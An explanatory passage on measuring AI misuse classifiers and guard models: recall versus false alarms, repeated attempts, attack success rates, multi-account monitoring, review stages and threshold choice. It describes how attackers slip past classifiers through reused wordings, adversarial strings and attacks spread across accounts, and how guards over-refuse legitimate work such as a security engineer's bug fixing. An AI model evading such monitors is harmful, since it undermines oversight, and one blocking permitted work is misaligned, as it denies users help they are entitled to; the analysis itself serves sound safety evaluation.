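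In the tests by Waibl and colleagues, Lakera Guard had the highest recall on jailbreaks, catching 95% of them, but it also flagged 82% of harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak. That error rate may be tolerable for a service whose honest users rarely write this way, but not for one used by novelists, who sometimes do. Harmless prompts that sound harmful are more common. *Exstill* (2026), a guard developer's own test, reports that gpt-oss-safeguard and two versions of Qwen3Guard flagged between 18% and 29% of such prompts, while the developer's guard flagged 10%.

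### Weighting requests by severity

Severity-weighted recall weights each dangerous request by the severity of its potential harm, then takes the share of the total weight that the classifier flags. The result depends on the weights the developer chooses. *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a test of medical advice from AI, gives mild, moderate and severe harms weights of 1, 8 and 24 because these numbers kept the ranking of systems stable. That makes the results easier to reproduce, but it isn't evidence that a severe harm is 24 times as bad as a mild one.

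Suppose a misuse test set has 70 mild, 20 moderate and 10 severe requests, and a developer uses the same weights. The total weight is 70 × 1 + 20 × 8 + 10 × 24 = 470. Classifier A flags 68 mild, 17 moderate and 5 severe requests. Classifier B flags 50, 18 and 10.

| Measure | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 90 / 100 = 90% | 78 / 100 = 78% |
| Severity-weighted recall | 324 / 470 = 69% | 434 / 470 = 92% |
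| Weighted by severity and chance of an answer | 74 / 87 = 85% | 73 / 87 = 84% |

Severity weights reverse the ranking, because A misses half of the worst requests and B catches them all. The last row also accounts for the model's refusals, assuming that the model would answer half of the mild requests, a quarter of the moderate ones and one in twenty of the severe ones. The weights then become 0.5, 2 and 1.2, and the two classifiers are almost equal, because the model would refuse most of the severe requests that A misses.

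That result depends heavily on the one-in-twenty figure. If the model would answer one in five severe requests, their weight rises to 4.8, and B leads 89% to 75%. The calculation also assumes that, within each grade, a classifier is equally likely to catch requests the model answers and requests it refuses. Karne's results suggest that this assumption overstates both classifiers' recall on answered requests, so a developer should measure recall on the severe answered requests directly if the test set has enough of them.

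## What does a miss rate mean over repeated attempts and several stages of review?

Most test sets count each dangerous request once, but a person can try again after a classifier blocks their request, and a harmful project may need many answers. The miss rate for single requests is therefore not the same as the chance that a person eventually gets an answer, or that a project gets all the answers it needs.

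Suppose the miss rate m is 10% and the errors are independent, so every attempt has a 10% chance of getting through whatever happened to the others. For n attempts:

chance that at least one gets through = 1 − (1 − m)ⁿ

chance that all n get through = mⁿ

chance that the classifier flags at least one = 1 − mⁿ

If a classifier misses 10% of harmful requests and each attempt is independent, someone who needs one answer and makes ten attempts has a 65% chance of getting at least one request past it. The classifier will almost certainly flag at least one of those attempts, because the chance that it misses all ten is 1 in 10 billion. A project that needs five separate answers, with one attempt at each, has a 1 in 100,000 chance of getting all five.

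A critic could quote the 65% and a developer the 1 in 100,000, and both would be correct. Which figure matters depends on what the developer does after a flag. If it only blocks the request, the person with the five-part project can keep trying. With up to ten attempts at each answer, their chance of getting all five rises to about 12%. With no limit on attempts, they will eventually succeed, after an average of 50 attempts, of which the classifier flags 45. If the developer instead bans the account at the first flag, and the person can't open another, the chance stays at 1 in 100,000. Banning at the third flag raises it to about 1 in 5,700.

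### When the same requests keep getting through

Classifiers tend to miss particular kinds of request, so their misses are often not independent. In the test by Tehabsim and colleagues, one added string of characters cut a detector's recall from 97% to 1%. The table compares three classifiers that each miss 10% of first attempts. It assumes that each person sticks to one kind of wording.

| Where the 10% comes from | At least one of ten attempts gets through | All five requests of a project get through | The classifier flags at least one of ten |
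|---|---|---|---|
| Every attempt has a 10% chance | 65% | 0.001% | almost 100% |
| One person in five uses a wording that gets through half the time, and the others never get through | 20% | 0.6% | 99.98% |
| One person in ten uses a wording that always gets through, and the others never get through | 10% | 10% | 90% |

In the last row, repeated attempts don't help nine people in ten, while the tenth gets every answer without triggering a flag. The five-part project is 10,000 times as likely to succeed as it would be if errors were independent. A developer who tests each request once can't tell the three classifiers apart. Testing ten rewordings of each request would show whether the misses fall on the same few requests.

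People can also switch from one kind of wording to another. If one kind in ten always gets through, someone who tries ten kinds has about a 65% chance of finding one that works. The chance is the same when errors are independent, but here the person can reuse the wording that worked. The five-part project then takes 14 attempts on average instead of 50, and the classifier flags 9 of them instead of 45. Someone who learns the wording from another person needs only five attempts and triggers no flags.

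In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in language models with no classifier attached. They put 100 harmful questions to two older Llama 2 models, 49 times each, under a range of settings. Under most settings, about 20% of individual replies complied. But the share of questions that drew at least one harmful reply in 49 tries varied widely, because under some settings many more questions had a small chance of drawing one instead of almost none.

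### Attack success rate

People who test AI systems by attacking them usually report an attack success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that, despite its name, this is the share of goals the attackers achieved, not the share of attacks that worked. A goal might be to get instructions for a phishing website, and some researchers count it as achieved if any one of several hundred attempts works.

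With one attempt per goal, the rate is related to the miss rate in a simple way:

attack success rate = miss rate × share of missed requests that the model answers

In the earlier example where the model refused most dangerous requests on its own, the miss rate was 10.5% but the attack success rate was 6%. A low attack success rate can therefore come from the model's refusals rather than from the classifier.

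If each independent attempt at a goal has a 1% chance of success, 392 attempts give a 98% chance of achieving it. Chouldechova and colleagues took the number 392 from a published comparison of two attack methods. With one method, the best of 392 replies counted for each goal, and 89% of goals were achieved. The other method had a single reply per goal and achieved 31%. They liken comparing these rates to comparing survival after two years on one medical treatment with survival after three years on another.

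Repeating a request unchanged can be enough to get a harmful answer. Chouldechova and colleagues asked a Llama 2 model 160 unaltered questions from another study 50 times each, and 83% of the questions drew at least one reply that counted as a success. The best of the 17 attack methods in the study that supplied the questions had achieved 88%, though with a different judge.

The judge, often another language model, also makes errors. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that both fail half the time. A judge that is 80% accurate on each could still report failure rates of 60% and 46%, because it makes different kinds of error on them. When successful attacks are rare, most of those the judge counts may be false alarms, as with a classifier's flags.

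A figure from adaptive testers is not comparable with a miss rate from a fixed test set, because the requests in a fixed set are written beforehand, while an adaptive tester chooses each attempt based on the result of the last. Suppose a tester fails 999 times and then finds a wording that always works. The success rate is 0.1% per attempt and 100% per goal, and the miss rate for the tester's next request using that wording is 100%. Similarly, testers found one serious vulnerability in 198,000 queries to Anthropic's newest classifiers, but this does not imply a miss rate of 1 in 198,000, because that one method drew detailed answers to most of the target questions.

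### Detecting people and projects

Recall per request can differ greatly from recall per person. If one careless person sends 900 dangerous requests and the classifier flags them all, while 100 careful people each send one that it misses, recall is 90% per request but 1 in 101 per person.

False alarms add up over an account too. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, a customer who sends 1,000 harmless requests has a 63% chance of triggering at least one flag, so a ban at the first flag would remove most heavy users. Waiting for three flags cuts the chance of a ban to 8%, and someone who sends ten dangerous requests will still almost certainly reach three if recall is 90% and the errors are independent. Errors often aren't independent for harmless users either, so a virologist whose ordinary work resembles weapons research could reach three flags in a morning.

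Some projects, like the Moscow procurement manager's, contain no request that is clearly dangerous by itself. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) describes another, in which people sought remote jobs under false identities and had an AI model draft cover letters and answer interview questions. If no single request counts as dangerous, recall per request is undefined, but a developer can still ask what share of such projects it catches.

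Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, tested a monitor for attacks spread over several accounts. They used cybersecurity exercises as stand-ins for real attacks. An ordinary monitor, which reads one conversation at a time, caught the distributed attacks only 20% of the time at settings where it caught nearly every attack that stayed within one conversation. The new monitor groups similar conversations from different accounts. Once a group contains enough suspicious material, a language model reads its most suspicious conversations together.

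With 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, and a false-positive rate of 1.47% for both monitors, the new monitor caught 65.8% of projects and the ordinary monitor caught 55%. Brown and colleagues counted a project as caught if the monitor refused any of its harmful requests. This is generous because a refusal at the last step may come too late, so they also measured how far each attack got before the first refusal. The new monitor stopped attacks about 30% earlier.

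A false-positive rate of 1.47% would mean 147,000 wrongful refusals in 10 million harmless conversations. The monitor's advantage also shrank as harmless traffic grew, and real traffic probably contains far more than 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one. The method therefore looks more useful for choosing accounts to review than for refusing requests automatically.

Six testers attacked the monitor for two months. It also helped against ordinary jailbreaks, because the testers reused variants of the same attack, even from different accounts, and the monitor flagged more of their requests as related activity built up. Repeated attempts give an attacker more chances, but they can also make later attempts easier to detect.

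### From misses to weeks of delay

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) replaces the miss rate with the time it takes to get around the safeguards. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) takes this definition from a British defence standard and also proposes safety cases for misuse.

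In the procedure Clymer and colleagues describe, experts write a set of harmful requests that represents one route to a large-scale harm. Paid testers then try to get useful answers to them, and the developer records how long each tester takes to get a given number of answers. Actual bans would interrupt this work, so the developer only tells testers when it would have banned them and adds time to their record. A separate team tries to open new accounts despite identity checks to measure how much time to add.

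The developer combines these times with experts' estimates of how attackers behave:

risk per year = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the expected number of attempts a year, and D is the expected damage from a successful attempt. The function f(t) describes how much time people are willing to spend, and p(t) is the chance of success after time t. Safeguards affect only p(t). If a person with an unguarded model reaches some chance of success after r requests, a person with a guarded model needs extra time to reach the same chance. The extra time is how long it takes to evade the safeguards for r requests. The model's contribution to risk is the risk with the guarded model minus the risk if the model did not exist.

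Suppose 100 people a year try the five-part project. Fifty will spend up to 10 weeks on it, 40 up to 20 weeks and 10 up to 40 weeks. The project takes 8 weeks with an unguarded model and 35 weeks without AI. Each flag leads to a ban, and opening a new account takes two days. The classifier misses 10% of first attempts, as before.

| Situation | Average delay from bans | Total time | People who would finish |
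|---|---|---|---|
| No AI model | none | 35 weeks | 10 |
| Unguarded model | none | 8 weeks | 100 |
| Classifier with independent errors | 13 weeks | 21 weeks | 10 |
| Classifier that always misses one kind in ten | 3 weeks | 11 weeks | 50 |
| The same classifier, after someone publishes the wording | none | 8 weeks | 100 |

If the classifier's errors are independent, the guarded model adds nobody to the 10 people who would have finished without AI. If the classifier always misses one kind of request, the model adds 40 people, or 90 once the wording of that request is public.

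A published wording can defeat the safeguards overnight, so Clymer and colleagues propose that testers keep working after release and that the developer have a month to fix any serious weakness or restrict access. In one of their simulations, risk passed the acceptable limit three months after the appearance of a method that defeated every safeguard. A month would be far too long if a few answers were enough to cause harm, and they acknowledge that their argument is hard to make in such cases.

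This approach works better than recall for assessing persistent attackers, because it includes the effort that their failed attempts take. But the result depends on how patient attackers are, and the developer has to rely on experts to judge that. Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters". They also limit it to novices with less than $30,000, so it gives little reassurance about expert attackers or governments.

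### Several stages of review

Blocking an answer requires only a flag, but a ban or a report to the police may require several decisions. In the system Clymer and colleagues imagine, repeated suspicious requests lead to a temporary suspension, then a warning, then a ban. A person reviews the worst cases and reports them to the authorities.

If a classifier detects 90% of dangerous cases, reviewers confirm 80% of those, and the developer acts on 70% of the confirmed ones, half of the dangerous cases lead to action:

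recall after all stages = 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.70 = 50%

Each percentage is a share of the cases left after the previous stage, so this calculation, unlike the one for two classifiers in a row, does not assume that the stages' errors are independent.

A perfect classifier would raise recall after all stages only from 50% to 56%. A more sensitive classifier could lower it by flagging more cases than reviewers can read. Suppose they can read 1,000 flagged cases a day, and a lower threshold raises detection from 90% to 95% but doubles the number of daily flags to 2,000. If the reviewers read a random half, overall recall falls from 50% to 27%. Overload is a realistic worry. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that could not keep up with the disturbing messages people sent to ChatGPT.

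Repeated requests don't make detection much more likely at the later stages of review. Ten dangerous requests give a classifier ten chances to flag an account, but a reviewer who reads the whole account and decides it is harmless has in effect dismissed all ten.

### Tumbler Ridge

On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier without alerting the police. In a letter to Canada's AI minister, OpenAI's vice president of global policy confirmed that an automated system had detected the account and that people had then reviewed it (O'Leary, 2026). The reviewers concluded that she had broken OpenAI's usage rules, but did not find the "credible and imminent planning" that the company required before referring a case to the police.

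The automated system flagged the account and reviewers confirmed the violation, but the case was missed at the referral stage. A more sensitive classifier would not have changed that decision, because the reviewers had already seen the account. The ban did not keep her off ChatGPT either, because she had a second account. OpenAI has a system meant to detect banned users who return, but it found that account only after her name became public. Better detection might have helped with the second account.

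OpenAI has since loosened its criteria, so that reviewers can refer an account even if the user has not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. O'Leary wrote that the company would refer the June 2025 account if it were discovered today. The same flag would now lead to a different outcome, with no change in the classifier's recall. It is not clear whether a referral would have prevented the killings. DW reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologized to the town for not alerting the police. In September, British Columbia sued the company in California over its failure to warn the police, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026).

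One case can't show how often OpenAI's reviewers declined to refer dangerous people, but a second look at old cases would give a better idea. Canada's AI minister said that OpenAI would reassess previously flagged accounts under the new criteria, but BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting* reports that the company did not specifically confirm this. If OpenAI did reassess them and published the results, outsiders could see how many accounts the old criteria had excluded.

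OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026 but gave no baseline for comparison (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). The figure could reflect looser criteria, more violent users or more users overall. OpenAI plans to publish a Community Safety Report in 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT teen safety*). If the report gives separate counts of the accounts that OpenAI's systems flagged, that reviewers confirmed and that the company referred, readers could calculate how many cases drop out at each stage, but not how many of those were dangerous.

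## Which error is worse, and where should the threshold be set?

To choose a threshold, a developer has to decide how many extra false alarms one more catch is worth.

### The cost rule

Suppose a request has a probability p of being dangerous. If the classifier flags it, the expected cost is (1 − p) × C(false alarm), because the flag is a mistake with probability 1 − p. If the classifier lets it through, the expected cost is p × C(miss). Flagging is the cheaper choice when

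(1 − p) × C(false alarm) < p × C(miss)

which rearranges to

p > C(false alarm) / (C(false alarm) + C(miss))

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives this threshold for any choice between two classes. If the two errors are equally bad, the classifier should flag a request when the probability that it is harmful exceeds 50%. If a miss is 999 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 0.1%, and the classifier should flag many requests that are almost certainly harmless. Elkan's example is a bank that declines a large card payment even though it is probably legitimate.

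The harm from each error is the difference between two outcomes. C(miss) is how much worse the outcome is when a dangerous request gets through than when the classifier flags it. That difference is small if the person could easily get the same answer elsewhere, even if they are planning something terrible.

The damage from an error can also vary from case to case. In Elkan's credit card example, the bank gains $20 by refusing a fraudulent payment and loses $20 by refusing a legitimate one. It loses the whole amount if it approves a fraudulent payment, and earns 2% of the amount if it approves a legitimate one. With these figures, the bank should refuse a $50 payment when the chance of fraud is above 23%, but a $1,000 payment when it is above 3.8%. By the same reasoning, a developer should set a lower threshold for questions about pathogens than for questions about petty fraud.

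The rule works only if the classifier's scores are real probabilities. *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) calls such scores calibrated: among requests that score 0.01, about one in a hundred is dangerous. A classifier trained on equal numbers of dangerous and harmless requests will not be calibrated for real traffic. If prevalence is the only thing that differs, Elkan's correction is simple when written as odds:

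real odds = odds from the score × (odds of danger in traffic / odds of danger in training)

If 1 in 100,000 requests is dangerous, a request that such a classifier scores at 0.999 has only about a 1% chance of being dangerous. A developer who wants to flag every request with more than a 0.1% actual chance of being dangerous should set the threshold on the raw score at about 0.99.

### A choice between two thresholds

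Take the earlier example of 10 million requests a day, of which 100 are dangerous, and suppose the developer can choose between two thresholds.

| | Higher threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 90% | 95% |
| False-positive rate | 0.1% | 1% |
| Misses per day | 10 | 5 |
| False alarms per day | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Precision | 0.9% | 0.09% |
| F1 | 0.018 | 0.002 |

The lower threshold catches 5 more dangerous requests and adds about 90,000 false alarms, or 18,000 for each extra catch. It is worth using only if a miss is more than 18,000 times as bad as a false alarm. The cost rule gives the same answer, because about 1 in 18,000 of the requests that score between the two thresholds is dangerous.

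F1 is about nine times as high at the higher threshold. That would be true whether a miss were ten times or ten million times as bad as a false alarm, because the formula doesn't account for how bad each error is.

A developer who picks the threshold with the best F1 is implicitly treating a miss as some number of times as bad as a false alarm, and that number depends on the classifier's quality. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, proved that for calibrated scores the best threshold is half the highest F1 the classifier can reach. If the highest F1 is 0.02, the threshold is 1%, which is right if a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm. If a better classifier reaches 0.5, the threshold rises to 25%, which is right if a miss is only 3 times as bad. For a classifier whose scores contain no information, flagging everything gives the best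 F1.

F1 is nevertheless a common way to compare these systems. The testing firm Artificial Analysis used average F1 as the headline number in a comparison of guardrail models it ran with NVIDIA. Two systems with almost the same F1 can flag very different numbers of harmless requests. *Exstill* reports that the developer's larger guard and the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard were within one point of F1 on all four averages, yet the developer's guard flagged less than half as many harmless prompts that sound harmful as Qwen3Guard did.

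### What beta means in F-beta

The weighted version of F1 is called F-beta:

F-beta = (1 + β²) × catches / ((1 + β²) × catches + β² × misses + false alarms)

In *Evaluation*, van Rijsbergen introduced β for a user who considers recall β times as important as precision. More exactly, β is the ratio of recall to precision at which a small gain in one makes up for an equal loss in the other. A miss counts β² times as much as a false alarm, so the popular F2 score, where β is 2, gives a miss four times the weight.

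In the example, F-beta favors the lower threshold only when β is above about 127, where a miss counts 16,100 times as much as a false alarm. The cost calculation put that ratio at 18,000. The figures differ because F-beta also depends on the number of harmful requests caught. Setting β² equal to the true cost ratio therefore gives a threshold that is too low, and the error grows as the classifier gets worse.

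### Net benefit

Medical statisticians have a measure that uses the cost ratio directly. According to *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, Vickers and Elkin introduced it in 2006 because the usual statistics did not show whether a test was worth using, while full decision analyses were too unwieldy for routine work. The measure is called net benefit:

net benefit = catches / n − (false alarms / n) × t / (1 − t)

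Here n is the number of cases and t is the probability above which a person would want to act. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* gives the example of a man who would have a prostate biopsy only if his risk of cancer were at least 20%. He is treating a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, since t / (1 − t) is 0.2 / 0.8, or one quarter.

The table gives the net benefit of the two thresholds, multiplied by n so that the unit is catches per day.

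| A miss is as bad as | Higher threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 100 false alarms | −10 | −905 |
| 1,000 false alarms | 80 | −5 |
| 18,000 false alarms | 89.4 | 89.4 |
| 50,000 false alarms | 89.8 | 93.0 |

A negative net benefit means the developer would do better with no classifier. F-beta can't show this, because it is never negative. Net benefit also lets people who disagree about how bad a miss is see whether their disagreement affects the choice of threshold. Someone who thinks a miss is as bad as 1,000 false alarms and someone who thinks it is as bad as 10,000 should both choose the higher threshold. The calculation needs the real prevalence of harmful requests, so a developer can't use the counts from a balanced test set without adjusting them.

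### Setting a budget for false alarms

A developer who is unwilling to put a number on the harm of a miss can instead set a limit on false alarms and look for the highest recall within it. Karne did this at six limits for Qwen3Guard and for the final retrained version, using the 105 test requests that Gemma had answered when they were worded least explicitly.

| False-positive rate on ordinary prompts | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1% | 2% | 5% | 10% |
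|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, original guard | 0% | 8% | 24% | 45% | 62% | 68% |
| Recall, retrained guard | 60% | 82% | 88% | 90% | 96% | 97% |
| Retrained guard's false alarms on prompts with alarming words | 0% | 2.5% | 4.8% | 8.6% | 17.7% | 25.8% |

The retrained guard is better at every limit, so a developer choosing between these two doesn't need to know the cost of either error.

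Choosing the limit is harder, and any choice implies how many false alarms are as bad as one miss, even if nobody states the number. If all 100 dangerous requests a day were like those in this test, raising the original guard's limit from 1% to 2% would add about 4,800 false alarms for each extra dangerous request caught. Going from 2% to 5% would add about 17,600 per extra catch, and going from 5% to 10% about 83,000. A developer who stops at 2% is acting as if one miss were as bad as between 4,800 and 17,600 false alarms.

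Some users can also get many more false alarms than others, even when the overall rate stays within budget. At the 10% limit, the retrained guard flags about a quarter of harmless prompts that contain alarming words, so a developer with many users who write such prompts needs a separate limit for them.

### Guaranteeing a maximum miss rate

The opposite approach is to set a limit on misses and then let through as many harmless requests as possible. *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to do this with a statistical guarantee. The classifier is a general-purpose language model that is given a written instruction and answers "block" or "allow". Many such models give no score, so there is no threshold to adjust. The method searches for a better instruction instead.

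Their simpler method has four steps:

1. A language model writes 20 candidate instructions, using one set of labeled examples.
2. The classifier runs with each instruction on a second set that played no part in the writing.
3. For each instruction, the method calculates an upper limit on the true miss rate, and rejects the instruction if this limit is above the ceiling.
4. From the instructions that remain, it picks the one that lets through the most harmless examples.

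The upper limit allows for luck in the sample. If an instruction misses none of 22 attacks, we can be 90% confident that its true miss rate is below 10%. With 20 candidates, one of them might do well by chance, so the method requires 99.5% confidence for each, which takes at least 51 attacks without a miss. Showing that the miss rate is below 1% at the same confidence would take about 530 attacks without a miss.

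This method fails if none of the 20 instructions is good enough. A second method rewrites instructions over 20 rounds, making the safe ones less strict and the unsafe ones stricter. Repeatedly checking results on the same examples would normally invalidate the guarantee, so the search gets only limited information about them.

Jawad and colleagues tested both methods mainly on prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker plants in text for an AI model to read. They used a confidence level of 90%. The simpler method found no acceptable instruction in 4 of 12 settings, while the second always found one. Whenever a method did find one, the miss rate on fresh test data stayed within the ceiling. These are the second method's results with GPT-5.4 mini on attacks hidden in ordinary documents:

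| Ceiling on the miss rate | Measured miss rate | Harmless texts blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 22% |
| 20% | 14% | 15% |
| 30% | 18% | 11% |

Blocking 11% of harmless texts would cause 1.1 million false alarms a day in the example, in return for a guarantee that still allows 30% of attacks through. A better classifier could reduce both kinds of error, but limiting misses does not limit false alarms, and Jawad and colleagues leave controlling both at once to later work.

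The guarantee also assumes that future attacks come from the same distribution as the labeled ones. A new mix of attacks, different users or an updated model can invalidate it, and it does not cover people who adapt to the classifier. In a separate test, attackers had up to 100 tries at each goal. With GPT-4o mini and the instruction chosen for a 10% ceiling, at most 7% succeeded, compared with about 80% for two ordinary ways of optimizing instructions, but the same instruction blocked 42% of harmless texts. For misuse, the sampling assumption is the bigger obstacle, because a developer has no random sample of the dangerous requests that people send.

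### How Google weighted errors for Gemini

Google DeepMind has published the weights it used in work that informed its deployed misuse probes. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes on the internal activity of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They scored each probe by a weighted average of its error rates:

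- Miss rates have a weight of 5.
- False-positive rates on harmless security questions, such as how the 2017 Equifax breach worked, have a weight of 2.
- False-positive rates on ordinary traffic have a weight of 50.

Kramár and colleagues wanted the probe almost never to flag ordinary prompts, but thought it acceptable to flag a harmless security question occasionally.

The weights apply to error rates, with ten times as much weight on the rate of ordinary false alarms as on the miss rate, but the two rates have very different denominators. With 100 dangerous requests among 10 million, one more miss raises the miss rate by a percentage point, while it takes 100,000 more false alarms to raise the false-positive rate by as much. Under these weights, one miss is therefore about 10,000 times as bad as one false alarm. If 1 request in 1,000 were dangerous, a miss would be only about 100 times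 as bad.

An earlier version of the work gave misses a weight of 1 instead of 5. Kramár and colleagues changed it because the miss rates were extremely high. For the probe they chose for further tests, the change had these effects:

| | Weight of 1 for misses | Weight of 5 for misses |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms, ordinary prompts | 0.2% | 0.7% |
| False alarms, security questions | 2.0% | 6.7% |
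| Misses, short attack requests | 16.7% | 8.6% |
| Misses, attacks rewritten as stories | 69.6% | 42.5% |

On short attack requests, the new weight adds about 6,000 false alarms for each extra request caught, at a prevalence of 1 in 100,000. The weights also affect which classifier ranks best. Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a classifier with a written instruction, had the eighth lowest weighted error under the earlier weights and the lowest under the final ones. Its decisions were the same in both cases.

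Kramár and colleagues set the thresholds on a smaller dataset that included ordinary prompts and short attacks but no harmless security questions. So neither the weight of 2 nor false alarms among security professionals influenced the thresholds, though the weight did affect the final scores.

### The case for putting recall first

The best argument for accepting many false alarms is that some missed requests could lead to large numbers of deaths. Suppose that stopping a dangerous request about pathogens has a one-in-a-million chance of preventing an attack that would kill 10,000 people. Each catch then saves 0.01 lives on average. At 18,000 false alarms per catch, the lower threshold in the example produces 1.8 million false alarms for each life saved. If each false alarm takes up five minutes of a user's time, that adds up to about 17 years, which is reasonable for saving a life. But if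 the chance is one in a hundred million, each life saved takes about 1,700 years of users' time.

Nobody knows the right figure, but another reason to start with a low threshold is that a developer soon learns if it is too low, because people complain when their harmless requests are blocked. A threshold that is too high may go unnoticed until something terrible happens, since people whose dangerous requests get through do not complain.

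Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, use recall as the main measure for all harmful content. They ran 14 open guards on 79,331 texts and ranked them by recall. Qwen3Guard's 4-billion-parameter version ranked first, catching 84% of the unsafe texts, while gpt-oss-safeguard caught 25%. They call recall "the critical metric" because they consider missing harmful content riskier than flagging safe content. They present this as a finding, but it is an assumption, because their experiments did not measure the harm from either error.

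The assumption also fits their data poorly. They removed texts about weapons, terrorism and cybercrime, the subjects where the case for recall is strongest. The largest remaining category was harassment, and another was profanity. Missing a swear word is not obviously worse than blocking a harmless message.

Their results imply that the top-ranked guard flagged about 46% of the safe texts. A guard that flagged everything would have ranked first, with a recall of 100%, and its F1 of 0.71 would have been higher than that of eight of the fourteen guards.

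The test could detect only one kind of false alarm. All 35,938 safe texts came from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of text that an automated system had scored for toxicity. Harsh and colleagues counted a text as safe if it scored 0.5 or less, and about 79% of the safe texts scored between 0.3 and 0.5. Many of these may be mildly offensive. When Harsh and colleagues moved the cut-off to 0.3, Qwen3Guard's precision rose from 69% to 97%, even though it flagged the same texts. The 46% is therefore a poor guide to how often the guard would block a nurse or a programmer. The other three collections contained no safe texts, so every guard had a precision of 100% on them.

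Counting Qwen3Guard's middle label, "controversial", as unsafe raised its recall from 47% to 84% and moved it from tenth place to first. Harsh and colleagues considered the extra false alarms justified. In their data, where 55% of the texts were unsafe, there was less than one extra false alarm for each extra unsafe text caught. If the same error rates held where 1 in 100,000 texts was unsafe, there would be about 105,000 extra false alarms for each extra unsafe text caught.

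Ranking by recall also can't separate guards that catch nearly everything. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) tested guards on medical questions, and Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma both blocked more than 98% of the harmful ones. Llama Guard 3 also blocked 6.4% of harmless clinical questions, while ShieldGemma blocked only 1.3%, so ShieldGemma was the better choice. Harsh and colleagues had called the same small version of ShieldGemma dangerously conservative because it missed 55% of their unsafe texts. How cautious a guard is on one test is therefore weak evidence of how it will behave on another.

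### The case for putting precision first

False alarms most affect people whose work resembles an attack, including some who prevent attacks. In ./techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a software engineer describes asking Claude Code to look for security weaknesses in his own product. It found and fixed one, but then the safeguards stopped the work. He could have applied for an exemption, but he objected to waiting several days, showing identification and giving up protections on how long Anthropic keeps his data. Instead he used GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, which confirmed a weakness and helped fix it.

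One angry blog post can't show how often this happens, but it illustrates two harms that a count of false alarms doesn't measure. A defender whose request is blocked may leave a real weakness unfixed, so a false alarm can be a security problem as well as a nuisance. And when a user moves to an unguarded model, the developer can no longer see any of that user's requests.

The engineer also argues that criminals use models without safeguards. If so, blocking their requests prevents little harm, and C(miss) is smaller than it seems. This argument is persuasive for tasks that open models do well, but much weaker for tasks that only the strongest closed models can do, where a developer has most reason to worry about a miss.

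Balanced error rates can still be impractical when dangerous requests are rare. *TRACE* (2026), a comparison of 18 guards, describes PolyGuard-8B's trade-off as more balanced, with a miss rate of 9.6% and a false-positive rate of 9.1% on prompts. In the example, PolyGuard-8B would catch about 90 dangerous requests a day and refuse about 910,000 harmless ones. General-purpose language models can be worse. In *Safety-Flag* (2026), they flagged 33% of harmless items on average and missed 18% of harmful ones, while the dedicated guard WildGuard flagged 13% and missed 11%.

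Too many false alarms can also overwhelm reviewers, but filtering alerts can discard genuine ones. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) tested language models as a last check on alerts about computer break-ins. In several designs, Gemini reduced false alarms but also dismissed real attacks, and recall fell from 53% to between 30% and 41%. In the best design, earlier stages gave the model fewer false alarms and more evidence about each attack. Gemini 4 then cut false alarms from 13.3 to 3.3 a day without dismissing any attack those stages had found. Better evidence can thus reduce one error without increasing the other, which changing the threshold cannot do.

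Precision should take priority over recall for most cybersecurity requests, where defenders and attackers ask similar questions and open models are often good enough for both. The case for prioritizing recall is stronger when the request is for help with weapons that could kill thousands, provided that false alarms do little harm.

### The cost depends on what follows a flag

The harm a false alarm does and the harm a correct flag prevents both depend on the action taken. A banned user who did nothing wrong may lose months of work, and a referral could bring the police to their home. After a fallback, the weaker model may still give a dangerous person some help, whereas a ban also stops that person's later requests, at least until they open another account.

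With several possible actions, a developer can apply the cost rule to each step up in severity:

probability needed = extra cost to a harmless user / (extra cost to a harmless user + extra harm prevented)

The costs in this table are invented, with a needless fallback as the unit.

| Action | Cost if the user is harmless | Harm prevented if the user is dangerous | Best when the probability of danger is above |
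|---|---|---|---|
| Fallback | 1 | 5,000 | 0.02% |
| Refusal | 5 | 10,000 | 0.08% |
| Ban | 1,000 | 20,000 | 9% |
| Police referral | 20,000 | 40,000 | 49% |

The same classifier needs four thresholds here, and the highest is more than 2,000 times the lowest. At the higher threshold in the earlier example, 0.9% of flagged requests were dangerous, so an average flag would justify a refusal but not a ban. A developer who used one threshold for everything would either ban many harmless users or let through many requests that a fallback could have handled with little disruption.

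Refusals also vary in quality. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* reports that a guard that blocks a question before the model sees it prevents the model from giving a useful refusal that responds to the person's situation. Someone who asks about a dangerous dose may need that response, so blocking the question can cause harm even when the classifier was right to flag it.

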